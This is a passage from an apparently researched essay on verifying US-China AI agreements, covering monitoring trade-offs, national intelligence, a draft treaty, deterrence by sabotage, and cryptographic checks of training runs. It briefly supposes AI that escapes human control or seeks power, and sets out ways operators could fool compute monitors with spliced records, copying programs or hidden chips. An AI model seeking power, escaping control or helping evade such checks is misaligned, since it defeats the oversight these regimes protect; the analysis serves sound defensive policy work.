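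The result depends on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that periods are short, so that B has little chance of arming before A can react, and this may not hold for AI. If λ were 0.2 in the example instead of 0.1, even certain detection wouldn't support a deal, because B would too often succeed before A could punish it. The length of a period depends on how often A gets new information. An inspector who visited a data centre every six months might discover a forbidden training run only after its owner had copied the finished model. More frequent checks would shorten the period, but they would probably also reveal more.

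### What makes the trade-off mild or severe

Coe and Vaynman think the trade-off depends partly on which other secrets are near the things inspectors come to see. They compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on building it into bombs. Fissile material is produced slowly, in a few large reactors and enrichment plants. Bomb-making is a smaller activity, which engineers could do at many military bases and disguise as tests of conventional explosives. Inspectors would have to visit those bases, where they would also see much unrelated military activity.

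Coe and Vaynman also consider the monitored society, including whether the state is open or closed and who runs the sites. If the army runs them, inspectors may learn about corruption or dissent in its ranks as well as about its weapons. A private firm's buildings are less likely to hold such secrets.

Vaynman's later paper, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), identifies three ways a new monitoring technology can change the trade-off.

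One way to make verification less risky for the monitored state is to improve unilateral monitoring. If the other state's satellites are good enough, it can do without inspectors. Using the pictures to check a treaty creates no new danger for the monitored state, since the satellites would have taken them anyway. Public satellite images can also make inspections less risky, because a government reveals nothing new by showing inspectors the location of a base that anyone can look up.

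Another is by changing demonstrable control, the monitored state's ability to confirm that a tool collects only what the two sides agreed. Vaynman compares a human inspector with a mounted camera. The monitored state can decide where the inspector goes and how long the visit lasts, and can even confiscate the inspector's notes. But it can't stop the inspector from looking around or find out what the inspector remembers. A camera has a fixed line of sight and a fixed resolution, and both sides can examine its recordings.

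The camera is better only if the monitored state understands how it works. To show that a sophisticated sensor collects nothing extra, the monitoring state may have to explain the sensor's design, which could itself be a military secret. Vaynman points out that old, familiar technology has an advantage here. She expects AI to do badly, because states keep their AI methods secret and even the developers of a neural network can't fully explain its results.

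The third factor is concealment. A technology makes a deal harder if it helps the monitored state hide violations, because the other side will want more intrusive inspections, and easier if it hides only legitimate secrets. Many technologies can hide both. For example, encrypting the traffic between a data centre's chips will protect a company's training methods from a foreign inspector, but it could also hide a forbidden training run.

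Vaynman's factors correspond to different parts of the model. Better satellites raise τ_c, demonstrable control keeps W_o^A low during inspections, and better ways of hiding violations lower both τ_c and τ_o.

### AI data centres as objects of inspection

Some technologies are easier to inspect safely than others. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to build AI far more capable than people is self-defeating, describes a theory by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that explains the difference using two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When it is low, a monitor needs more access to be sure of what it is seeing. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors are more likely to learn things unrelated to the deal.

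Ballistic missiles in fixed silos are easy to identify and have few civilian uses. Biotechnology is at the opposite extreme, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. Uranium enrichment is in between. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors need to go inside, but they won't learn much there about tanks or aircraft.

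The distinguishability of an AI data centre depends on what the agreement limits. Monitors could check a limit on the size of data centres much as they would check a limit on missile silos. Distinguishability is low for a limit on training runs or military uses of AI because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, finding a data centre reveals little about how its owner uses it.

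Negotiators could avoid part of this problem by limiting all large training runs, whatever their purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the years between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Inspectors would not have had to tell lorry factories from tank factories, but the economic cost would have been enormous. A cap on all large training runs would also cost the civilian economy something, though much less than giving up lorries. Monitors would still have to distinguish training from other kinds of computing.

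Integration is high under any of these rules. One cluster of chips may serve a chatbot and an intelligence agency on the same day. Three companies share the Colossus 2 site, so an inspector checking one might walk past the machines of the other two. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors sent only to certify the amount of compute at a site could also learn about its security systems and weaknesses in its hardware.

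What inspectors learn about a data centre could help an attacker. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). An enemy can find a large data centre without an inspector's help, but an inspector might notice which substation or cooling plant an attacker could hit to shut down the whole site.

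Governments could reduce integration by choosing where to build data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, so that close monitoring reveals less. This would help more with future sites than with existing ones. It also wouldn't protect secrets about AI, such as how a laboratory trains its models, because inspectors would be looking at the machines used for training.

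If the agreement covers training runs, data centres therefore look much more like biotechnology than like missile silos. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts that AI will probably have wide military and civilian uses, but concludes that states could still control the development of superintelligence without an ideal trade-off. In the model, this could be right if a race threatened both sides with disaster, because conflict would then be worth much less to A, even with everything its inspectors had learned, and S would be larger. But both governments would have to believe in the danger, and a government that expected to win the race safely would not.

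### A US-China rule on declaring training runs

In *Proving the Negative*, an article in War on the Rocks, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, applies the argument to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Both countries would declare in advance every training run above a certain amount of compute, and any undeclared run above that threshold would be a violation. The agreement would only give each country warning of what the other was doing, without requiring either to slow down. Daley considers this weaker than a cap on capabilities but still useful.

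National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters to keep records that they couldn't secretly alter. A secretariat run jointly by the two countries would receive specified parts of these records and compare them with inventories of chips. If something didn't match, the secretariat could ask for limited access to the site. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would happen after one.

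To check whether a run stayed below the threshold, the secretariat might want to know how many chips a site had, how its operator had connected them, how busy they were and what they were computing. Daley thinks a monitor with this information could also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks were and which sites did national security work. It might even learn how a leading laboratory organised its training.

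Daley accepts that satellites, remote sensors and automated analysis can reduce the need for inspectors. But he argues that analysis that gets more out of less data also improves collateral inference, meaning conclusions about matters other than compliance. Suppose a laboratory reports only whether each run was above or below the threshold. A single report reveals very little, but after two years of reports an analyst might know how often the laboratory experimented and when it was preparing something large, especially after comparing the dates with power use, job advertisements and published papers. The monitored state also has to consider what future AI systems could find in data that its rival has stored.

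In the worked example, the transparency requirement is satisfied once A detects more than half of B's attempts, so better analysis that raises detection from 0.6 to 0.9 does not help make the deal possible. If that improvement also raised W_o^A from 5.0 to 6.0, the deal would fail. A could try to prevent this by collecting less data as its analysis improved, keeping detection at 0.6. But it would have to persuade B that it was collecting less, and B would still have to guess what A could infer from the data it did collect.

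Daley thinks the problem reinforces itself. A state that fears collateral inference provides less data. Its rival becomes less sure that the state is complying and asks for more access, which makes the state more afraid. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use the remaining uncertainty to demand even stricter monitoring. A technically better monitor can therefore make agreement harder.

Daley's proposed remedy, filterability, extends Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control from a single tool to the whole monitoring system. The evidence of compliance should be separable from everything else, and the monitored state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He says it is conjecture whether this could work for advanced AI against a hostile state, and points out that no such safeguard could control what intelligence agencies infer from their other sources.

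The effect described in the argument about analysis seems real, but nobody has shown how large it would be. Daley gives no estimate of how much a rival could learn from two years of declarations. It might learn very little if the declarations were brief and infrequent. American and Chinese officials may still worry about what a rival could learn. Asia Society expects disputes over access and verification to trouble even the current talks, which involve no inspections.

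Daley also says that a country would refuse the rule, however safe the monitoring was, if it had a large lead and expected that lead to bring a lasting military advantage. Such a country would gain little from warning and would lose the benefit of surprise.

### What the model leaves out

In the basic model, A sometimes misses an attempt to arm but never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results, but that a high rate would make a deal harder to sustain, because B could be punished even though it had complied. False alarms could be common with AI if monitors often mistook other large computing jobs for training runs.

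Coe and Vaynman also ignore the cost of monitoring, which they expect to be tiny compared with the cost of an arms race. That would be true of inspectors' salaries, but it might not be true of equipment that slowed down hundreds of thousands of AI chips, depending on its design.

Another simplification makes inspections look safer for B than they are. In the model, B can cancel A's advantage by ending the inspections. This is reasonable if the inspectors have been counting aircraft, since B can move the aircraft. But if they learn an important algorithm for training models, A keeps that knowledge, and the harm to B could last even if B expelled the inspectors the next day.

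A might also profit from stolen knowledge for years without breaking the deal, for example by passing its rival's training methods to its own companies. Coe and Vaynman leave out this benefit because they count what inspectors learn only when it affects a conflict or an arms race. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that states have cared about leaks of trade secrets in past agreements, though less than about leaks that created serious security risks. Trade secrets and security risks may be hard to separate for AI, because the same method can improve a commercial chatbot and a military planning system.

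A and B also know all the numbers in the game except whether B has just tried to arm. Real governments would have to guess how much a conflict would be worth to the other side and how much inspections would add to that value. Vaynman argues that AI makes this guess much harder, since the monitored state no longer knows which pieces of information could be dangerous when a rival's systems combine them. A cautious government might refuse harmless inspections.

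Finally, Coe and Vaynman treat each state as a single decision-maker that can calculate how much detection is enough. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, argues that how much is enough is a political decision. By early 1963 Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban and Washington was asking for seven, and neither number came from the seismologists. A legislature that disliked an AI agreement could always demand a higher chance of detection than inspectors could provide.

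### When one side monitors far better than the other

So far only B has been able to arm. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm and both admit inspectors. Without inspections, a deal is possible if

δS ≥ T_A/(λ_A + τ_A(1 − λ_A)) + T_B/(λ_B + τ_B(1 − λ_B)).

Here T_A is A's temptation to cheat, which Coe and Vaynman calculate much as they did B's, and τ_A is the chance that B detects an attempt by A. The symbols for B are defined the same way. Each fraction is the reward a state would need in order not to cheat, and it is larger when that state's cheating is harder to detect. The savings from the deal have to cover both states' rewards.

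Suppose each state's temptation is 0.13, each λ is 0.1, and δS is 0.5. If each state detects the other's attempts with probability 0.6, the fractions add up to about 0.41 and a deal is possible. Now suppose A detects every attempt by B, while B detects only one in five of A's. The average is still 0.6, but the sum rises to about 0.59 and no deal is possible. A's excellent satellites can't make up for B's poor ones, because B can't reliably tell whether A is cheating.

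The better monitor therefore has a reason to want its rival to see more. It could admit more inspectors, but they must not learn so much that they endanger its own security. Coe and Vaynman find that no deal exists if this trade-off between transparency and security is too severe for either state.

Reciprocal inspections don't remove the problem, because what each side learns doesn't necessarily cancel out. In the extended model, a state that wants to exploit the deal can shut out the other's inspectors before it starts a conflict, while its own inspectors still have access. If each state could get 5.5 out of a total of 10 by doing this, no deal would satisfy them both, even with equal inspections.

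Equal inspections may also benefit one side more than the other. A state with a large intelligence service can combine an inspector's remark about a power line with intercepted messages and satellite pictures, while a state without these may not know why the power line matters. The same visit would then add more to the first state's strength in a conflict than to the second's. The second state would have good reason to refuse the inspections, and the first would lose the deal.

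On the other hand, the better monitor may have less left to learn from inspections. Its satellites and spies have already improved its prospects in a conflict, with or without a deal, so only what the inspectors add counts against the security requirement. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the kind of secret. An inspector who confirmed the size and position of large data centres would change very little, because satellites have already revealed them. A first visit could be most valuable for learning how a laboratory trains its models, since satellites reveal almost nothing about that.

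China could object to inspections because its data centres are less documented, so American inspectors would have more to learn there. The United States could object to a limit on what AI models can do, because verifying it would bring Chinese inspectors much closer to the weights that American companies keep secret. In the model, either objection alone would be enough to prevent a deal.

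## The view that unequal national monitoring can still support agreements

Two governments could avoid both of these objections to inspectors by agreeing to have no site visits. Each would instead check the other with its own satellites, spies and records, much as the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missile launchers under SALT I in the 1970s.

The monitored state gives up very little under such an agreement, because its rival would be watching anyway. Neither government needs the other's permission, so a quarrel can't end the monitoring in the way that Russia ended its reports under the Vienna Document. Governments also tend to believe evidence that their own people have collected. A suspicious government might think that someone had bribed the international inspectors, or that the owner of a data centre had tidied it up before they came, and would want to check for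 itself. (Governments can believe their own evidence too readily, as the American and British governments did about Iraq's weapons in 2003.)

The two states don't have to be equally good at detecting violations. In the earlier example, where the loss from getting caught was three times the gain from cheating, a one-in-four chance of discovery was enough to deter cheating. If the United States would discover 90% of China's violations and China would discover 30% of America's, both governments would lose on average by cheating. Coe and Vaynman's condition for a deal without inspections can also be met when detection is unequal. With the values used earlier for two states that can both arm, a state that detected every violation could make a deal with one that detected only about 28%.

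### Methods that need no access

Wasil and colleagues list five methods a government can use without a rival's approval: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. They call all five "national technical means", a looser use of the term than in arms-control treaties.

Governments could gather financial intelligence by requiring banks to flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware, then comparing the payments with customs records. American banks already report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. In the early 2010s, one of these reports led investigators to an international bribery scheme and resulted in the seizure of more than $100 million. A buyer of AI chips could try to avoid detection by using shell companies.

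Several of the other methods have been used outside AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses satellite images to check what governments tell it and to plan its visits. A private group, the Open Nuclear Network, used commercial satellite images to find new tunnels and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. Economists have compared China's energy use with its reported growth and suggested that the official growth figures were too high. These cases all involve physical sites or national totals, which are easier to observe than software.

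Wasil and colleagues accept that each method has weaknesses, but expect a combination to cover many of them. If each of the five had a 20% chance of detecting a violation, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one would succeed would be

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

A government with mediocre satellites and few spies might reach the level it needed in this way. But the failures would probably be related. A state that made its own chips, paid for them through its own banks and ran them underground beside a power plant could defeat four of the methods at once. Its rival would then depend on a whistleblower, and the chance of detection would fall back to 20%. China could attempt all of this, though with far fewer chips than if it also bought them abroad.

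### A draft treaty with two national verifiers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is an American organisation whose researchers believe that AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone. Four of them wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that combines national intelligence with inspections. Under the treaty, members of a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility.

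An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the coalition. A Coalition Technical Body would keep registers of chips and coordinate inspections. Alongside it, the American and Chinese governments would each run their own verification effort, based on their existing intelligence services. Scher and colleagues believe both governments would insist on this. They also think it would be unprecedented to give an international body an intelligence service good enough to satisfy both governments.

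The draft treats the two leading states very differently from the other members.

| | United States and China | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| The technical body's information about compliance | All of it, with nothing filtered or withheld | No general right to it |
| Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Information on every declared run, and inspectors on site who can each refuse approval | No right to inspectors who can refuse approval |
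| Council discussions | Full membership | By invitation, with the sensitive information needed to take part |
| Disputes | A veto over the Council's decisions | Whatever relevant information the Council considers appropriate |
| Tests of other countries' models | The technical body's full results | Possibly a list of the tests and a summary of the results |
| Inspections of suspected sites | Can request or block them | Can request them |

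The technical body's director could also give members, or the public, more detail about the tests if doing so might reduce the chance of human extinction. Other members could take part in some of the monitoring, for example while a country was gathering its chips into declared facilities. The Council could admit more states, but the clause on unfiltered information names only the United States and China, so a new Council member would gain a veto but might not gain the same access to information.

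This clause could discourage other countries from helping. If Japan gave the technical body a secret report about a Chinese data centre, the body would have to pass it to China, so a government with a good source in Beijing might prefer to keep its reports to itself. The draft also requires the body to protect state secrets and to reveal whistleblowers' identities only when strictly necessary, but does not explain how the body could do that while withholding nothing.

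Members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other sensors, and not to deliberately conceal things from them. Scher and colleagues borrowed this rule from Cold War treaties. It would help a state with weak monitoring. If a government hid a data centre underground so that satellites couldn't find it, hiding it would itself be a violation, and its rival wouldn't have to prove what the chips had computed.

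Even so, Scher and colleagues don't think national means would detect every dangerous violation. They say that a data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, working at 40% of its top speed, could break the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks. This is why the draft also requires continuous monitoring inside declared facilities, as well as whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

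National monitoring would work much better with a looser limit. If the limit were 10²⁷ operations, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about four years to exceed it. But the limit would become less useful as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. The smallest site that monitors have to find shrinks at the same rate, for example from 10,000 chips to about 1,100 in two years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on algorithms, which is even harder to observe from outside.

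### Deterrence by surveillance and sabotage

The draft treaty would let members use cyberattacks or military force, as a last resort, against anyone developing superintelligence. The Council would review each attack afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, it could not condemn an American or Chinese attack unless the attacker agreed.

Some writers think the threat of sabotage could restrain rivals without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a great power would disable a rival's project before it produced AI that could dominate other states or escape human control. Since each side would expect this of the other, neither would try to build such AI. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which any nuclear attack would bring an equally devastating reply.

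The proposal begins with espionage, since a state has to know what its rival is building. If it saw a dangerous project, it could tamper with the training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the site's cooling or power supply, then bomb the site, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that defending against all this is impractical. Nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. They estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still get into it.

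Under this arrangement, a government has to leave its own projects open to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree not to fortify their data centres, just as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against missiles. They also advise against trying to make AI companies secure enough to keep out a superpower, partly because the attempt could alarm the other side. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar regime and says it may come about by default. It notes that the threat of attack alone could lead governments to police their own developers.

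### When only one side can see or strike

MAIM depends on both sides being able to find a dangerous project and stop it. If the United States could do this to China but China couldn't do it to the United States, the threat would restrain China and leave the United States free to continue. China could threaten something else, such as American satellites or shipping, and Hendrycks and colleagues mention threats against targets outside AI. But China would first have to discover the project, and the United States might not believe that China would risk a wider war over a data centre.

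China might instead be able to attack American sites without being able to tell what they were used for. Suppose a forbidden American project would do China 10 units of harm if it succeeded, and an attack would certainly stop the project but do China 2 units of harm. China would then do better to attack any site it thought had more than a 20% chance of housing such a project. If it knew only that the chance was 30%, it would attack, and seven times out of ten it would destroy a harmless data centre. The United States would also have little reason to comply, since China might bomb its data centres either way.

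A government that could be attacked by mistake has a reason to let its rival see more of its AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on this incentive when they argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. Deterrence would then lead to cooperative monitoring, but each side would again have to worry about what inspectors might learn. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI systems could inspect sites and report only whether they were complying.

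*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises several objections. The threat works only on leaders who already believe in it, and in a crisis an important decision-maker may not have heard of it or may not take it seriously. Rivals might also escalate, possibly to nuclear war. If the stand-off lasted for years, each state would want AI systems that strongly favoured its own side and policed the others, and such systems might be more inclined to seek power.

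Hendrycks and colleagues' proposals address some of these concerns. They agree that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge, and they want governments to make clear in advance which actions could prompt which responses. They also want data centres to be far from cities, and they argue that better cyberweapons would make bombing less likely. They present MAIM as a description of the existing situation and say that physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They do not want the stand-off to last for decades and hope that it would give way to slow development of superintelligence, supervised by several countries. *Against racing to AGI* itself points out that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation, so the danger of deterrence has to be compared with that risk.

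Hendrycks and colleagues like covert cyberattacks partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, which helps to disguise sabotage. But an attack that the victim mistakes for a software fault doesn't make it fear its rival. It would be more dangerous for a laboratory to mistake an ordinary fault for a foreign government's attack, because its own government might retaliate.

### Rules about what chips compute

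Harack and colleagues have doubts about checking computations from outside, but they call unilateral monitoring "of limited use" for this rather than useless. Wasil and colleagues likewise accept that their five methods could miss violations that exist only in software.

Hendrycks and colleagues are more optimistic about spying. They claim that a single undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a messaging program, would be enough to spy on projects at most AI companies. Both groups could be right. A government might read a laboratory's messages for a year, until a routine software update cut off its access a week before a forbidden training run. Its rival, unaware of this, might still be afraid to cheat, but the government would no longer know whether anyone was cheating. Such spying may therefore be better at deterring violations than at reassuring the government that does it.

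Supporters of national monitoring can reply that states should set limits on things they can observe, such as the size of data centres or their power supply. But these limits are crude, because a cap on data centres would treat chips that DeepSeek plans to use for answering questions the same as chips used to train a dangerous model.

### The weaker monitor's share

A treaty that deters both sides may still leave one of them much less secure. In the example where the United States detects 90% of violations and China 30%, China is only slightly above the 25% it needs. If a government caught cheating lost only twice its possible gain, instead of three times, the required detection rate would rise to about 33%, and only American monitoring would still be good enough. China would also suffer more from any mistake in estimating these numbers, which no government can measure precisely.

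China might still prefer this treaty to none, because without one it would have the same satellites and spies, and its rival would be unrestrained. The two governments could also make the agreement safer for China by increasing the penalty for cheating or choosing limits that are easier to check from outside. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, both governments would receive the same information from the technical body, which would probably help the weaker monitor more.

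Countries with little monitoring ability of their own are in a worse position, because they would largely have to rely on what Washington and Beijing told them. If each accused the other of cheating, a third country might not know which to believe. If both reported no violations, that would offer some reassurance, since each would normally want to expose the other. But it would mean little if both were cheating and had agreed to ignore it.

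### Why a leader might refuse to be watched

Even if two rival countries could monitor each other well, they would still need a reason to agree to it. Daley argues that they would want to warn each other about large training runs if both expected to go on developing AI and neither expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. Each would also have to care more about avoiding surprise than about keeping its own work secret, since a government that suddenly found itself behind might have to launch an emergency programme to catch up.

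A leader that expects its lead to last would see this differently. Suppose it values a lasting lead at 100 and warning of its rival's training runs at 5. If letting the rival watch would reduce its chance of a lasting lead by more than five percentage points, it should refuse. The country that is behind would welcome the same arrangement. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that they were equally strong and both vulnerable. AI agreements may lack that basis if one side thinks it can win permanently.

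A government that expected AI to greatly speed up AI research soon would have a strong reason to hide its work, even if its lead were as short as the present American one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Hendrycks and colleagues consider what could happen if AI systems took over AI research and made it ten times faster. A country that reached this point six months before its rival would make as much progress in those months as it would have made in about five years at the old pace.

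If the leading country refuses to sign, its rival can still watch it with satellites and spies, but the leader is free to hide as much as it likes. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that a leader that expected sabotage couldn't count on keeping its lead and might accept inspections to protect its data centres. The threat of sabotage works only if the rival can find and damage the leader's most important project, and a large lead in AI might improve the leader's defences against cyberattack.

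Scher and colleagues appeal instead to the leading state's fear of its own technology. They accept that the United States would give up its lead under their treaty, but argue that the danger of human extinction makes this worthwhile. They say that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to it.

A government might also sign while unsure whether any lead would last, then change its mind after a breakthrough in one of its laboratories. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, it would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving and either disable its large chip clusters or send them abroad. If it thought the breakthrough would give it a permanent advantage, it might break those rules as well.

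## The view that compliance can be proved without exposing secrets

Satellites and spies can't reliably show what a rival's chips are computing, and inspectors who could find out might also learn too many other secrets. Some researchers think good design can solve this problem. A monitor only needs to know whether the other state has complied, and a computer could work that out without showing anyone the evidence.

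Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Dong, a Chinese researcher, makes a similar claim in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published on Tsinghua University's website. Dong says modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data.

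In Coe and Vaynman's model, such tools would raise the chance of detecting a violation without making the monitoring state much stronger in a conflict. They wouldn't have to be perfect, since a deal in the model can survive some leaks.

### From counted chips to a pass or fail

Suppose the United States and China agree to check each other's data centres in the same way, and China wants to check one that an American company operates. The company first declares how many AI chips it has and where they are. Chinese inspectors then count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can remove any unnoticed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that states could start doing this immediately, because these checks require access rather than new technology. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to visit often at first, and later only when the operator changes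 its hardware, when the other state demands a visit, or at random.

At this stage China learns the number and type of chips, the location of the building and some of its layout, but not what the chips are computing. Most of this is already public for a site like Colossus 2, but a military site is more sensitive. Harack and colleagues suggest studying whether inspectors could check containerised data centres before the armed forces move them to a secret location.

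As the chips work, the operator records each piece of work and calculates a short code from the record, called a cryptographic commitment. One common method turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find another file with the same code. The operator sends China the code and keeps the file. If the operator later produces the file, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that the operator hasn't altered it. For a training run, each record might contain the model's internal numbers before and after a short stretch of training, along with the data and code used for it.

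A commitment can't show that a record was true, so China also needs confidence in how the operator produced it. Harack and colleagues describe two methods. One relies on confidential computing, a feature of some recent AI chips that hides data even from the machine's owner and lets the chip certify which program it ran. The other uses network devices that calculate codes for the data passing through them. In either case, China learns the number of codes and when they arrive, but not the contents of the records. The timing alone could support the kind of inference Daley warned about, though the operator could reduce this risk by sending codes at a constant rate.

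The operator might also leave out the records of a forbidden run. The declared work therefore has to account for nearly everything the counted chips could have done, and electricity meters at the site can help to check this. However, Harack and colleagues warn that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can reveal a chip's data even when it uses confidential computing. They say totals over longer periods don't pose the same danger, so China would receive only totals.

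Once the operator has sent the codes, China chooses some of the records at random. If China chose earlier, the operator would know which records it could safely falsify. The operator takes the originals to a data centre that both sides have inspected. Computers there check that each record matches its code, repeat the work and compare the results.

China might worry that the Americans would rig the test in this building, and the Americans might worry that China would copy the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes an arrangement in which the monitoring state supplies and guards the computers, while the monitored state controls the room around them. American guards would block radio signals, watch what appeared on the screens and search people as they left. Harack and colleagues propose that the two sides build and secure the centre together. If they kept it off every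 network, couriers could bring the encrypted data and the keys separately.

If the security works, China never sees the model, the training data or the code. But all of these would be inside the centre during the test, so a security failure there could be very damaging.

Each check sends only one bit of information out of the building, a "pass" or a "fail", so 300 checks a month would give China 300 bits. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so smuggling it out through the results would take more than four billion years.

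A few bits of information can still be valuable. A dishonest monitor could hide a yes-or-no question inside a test, such as whether the laboratory uses a certain training method. Recomputation has a good defence against this. Both sides can read the checking program beforehand, and an honest operator knows that every record should pass. China then learns from a pass only that the record was accurate, and the operator would immediately query an unexpected fail.

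This defence works less well if China wants to test what a model can do. The operator may not know the result in advance, and China will want to keep the questions secret so that the operator can't prepare for them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a program that would let the tests run the model without reading its individual numbers. Showing the operator more of the tests would reassure it further but also make cheating easier.

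A failed check could lead to much more disclosure, because the two sides would have to find out whether the operator had forged the record or a machine had made an error. The same paper suggests that the monitoring state could ask for an explanation, then investigate a particular point, and finally demand more intrusive checks. It also suggests that AI systems could one day do the investigating, because the two sides could erase the systems' memories afterwards. Until then, an honest state might have to reveal secrets because of a faulty chip.

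### How many records to check

If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the monitor checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records are false, the chance that 300 random checks will find at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than 300.

| Share of records that are false | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
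|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | about 30,000 |

As a result, the method needs fairly little compute. In the earlier example, a customer used 20,000 H100s for 60 days. If the operator divides that work into 100,000 equal records, each covers about 52 seconds of work by all the chips. A shared data centre with 500 H100s could repeat 300 of them in about a week.

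But 1% of a very large site's work can still exceed a treaty limit. At 40% of their top speed, the chips at Colossus 2 could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in 30 days. One percent of that is 3 × 10²⁵, or 30 times the limit of 10²⁴ operations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. A monitor would need about 9,000 checks a month at this site to have a 95% chance of catching a hidden run of 10²⁴ operations.

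The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false record. If it did so only half the time, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of finding a violation, rather than 95%. Honest records can also fail a check, because some AI computations give slightly different results each time they are run. If one honest record in 1,000 failed, a monthly round of 300 checks would have a 26% chance of raising a false alarm, and a year without one would be very unlikely.

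*Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that engineers could remove this randomness with little overhead when a model is answering questions. For training, it cites experiments in which the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. Monitors could also repeat a failed check before accusing anyone.

### Forged records that would pass

An operator could defeat random sampling by making records that are almost all correct. Suppose it joined the first half of one training run to the second half of another and declared them a single run. Only the record at the join would fail a check, and 300 random checks of 100,000 records would have a 0.3% chance of including it.

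*Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore recommends running tests that need little computation on every record and fully recomputing a few. One test could look for sudden jumps in the model's internal numbers. Another could check whether the model has best memorized the data on which it was supposedly just trained. The rules could also require the operator to start from random numbers and use the training data in a random order, to stop it from arranging the data to produce a prepared result. This last rule wouldn't work for training methods in which the model generates new data as it learns.

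The operator could instead write a dishonest program. A program presented as training a model might just copy in numbers from a model trained elsewhere, and recomputation would repeat the copying. Monitors could require all training programs to follow a standard structure, which would leave fewer places to hide such a trick. Researchers have tested some of these defences, but only to a limited extent, and the paper accepts that an attacker might find a new method.

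### Chips that nobody declared

The records cover only declared chips, however good they are. If a government kept 10,000 chips in an unknown building, every record from its declared sites could be true and every check could pass. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a sensible violator will choose the route where detection is least likely. If monitors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 30% at hidden ones, such a violator would use a hidden site and face about a 30% chance of detection.

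Counting chips at known sites doesn't solve this unless the monitor also knows how many chips the country has in total. Outside estimates of China's total differ so widely that any Chinese declaration within their range would be hard to dispute.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, since developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites. Monitors could follow random samples of new chips until their owners destroyed them. They would learn who owned the chips and where they were, but wouldn't need to see any models. Chips sold before tracking began would be harder to trace.

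Manufacturers could also build chips that stop working without a regularly renewed licence. Hidden chips would become useless, but whoever issued the licences could switch off a rival's data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Each government would still have to believe that the others couldn't bypass the rule in a war.

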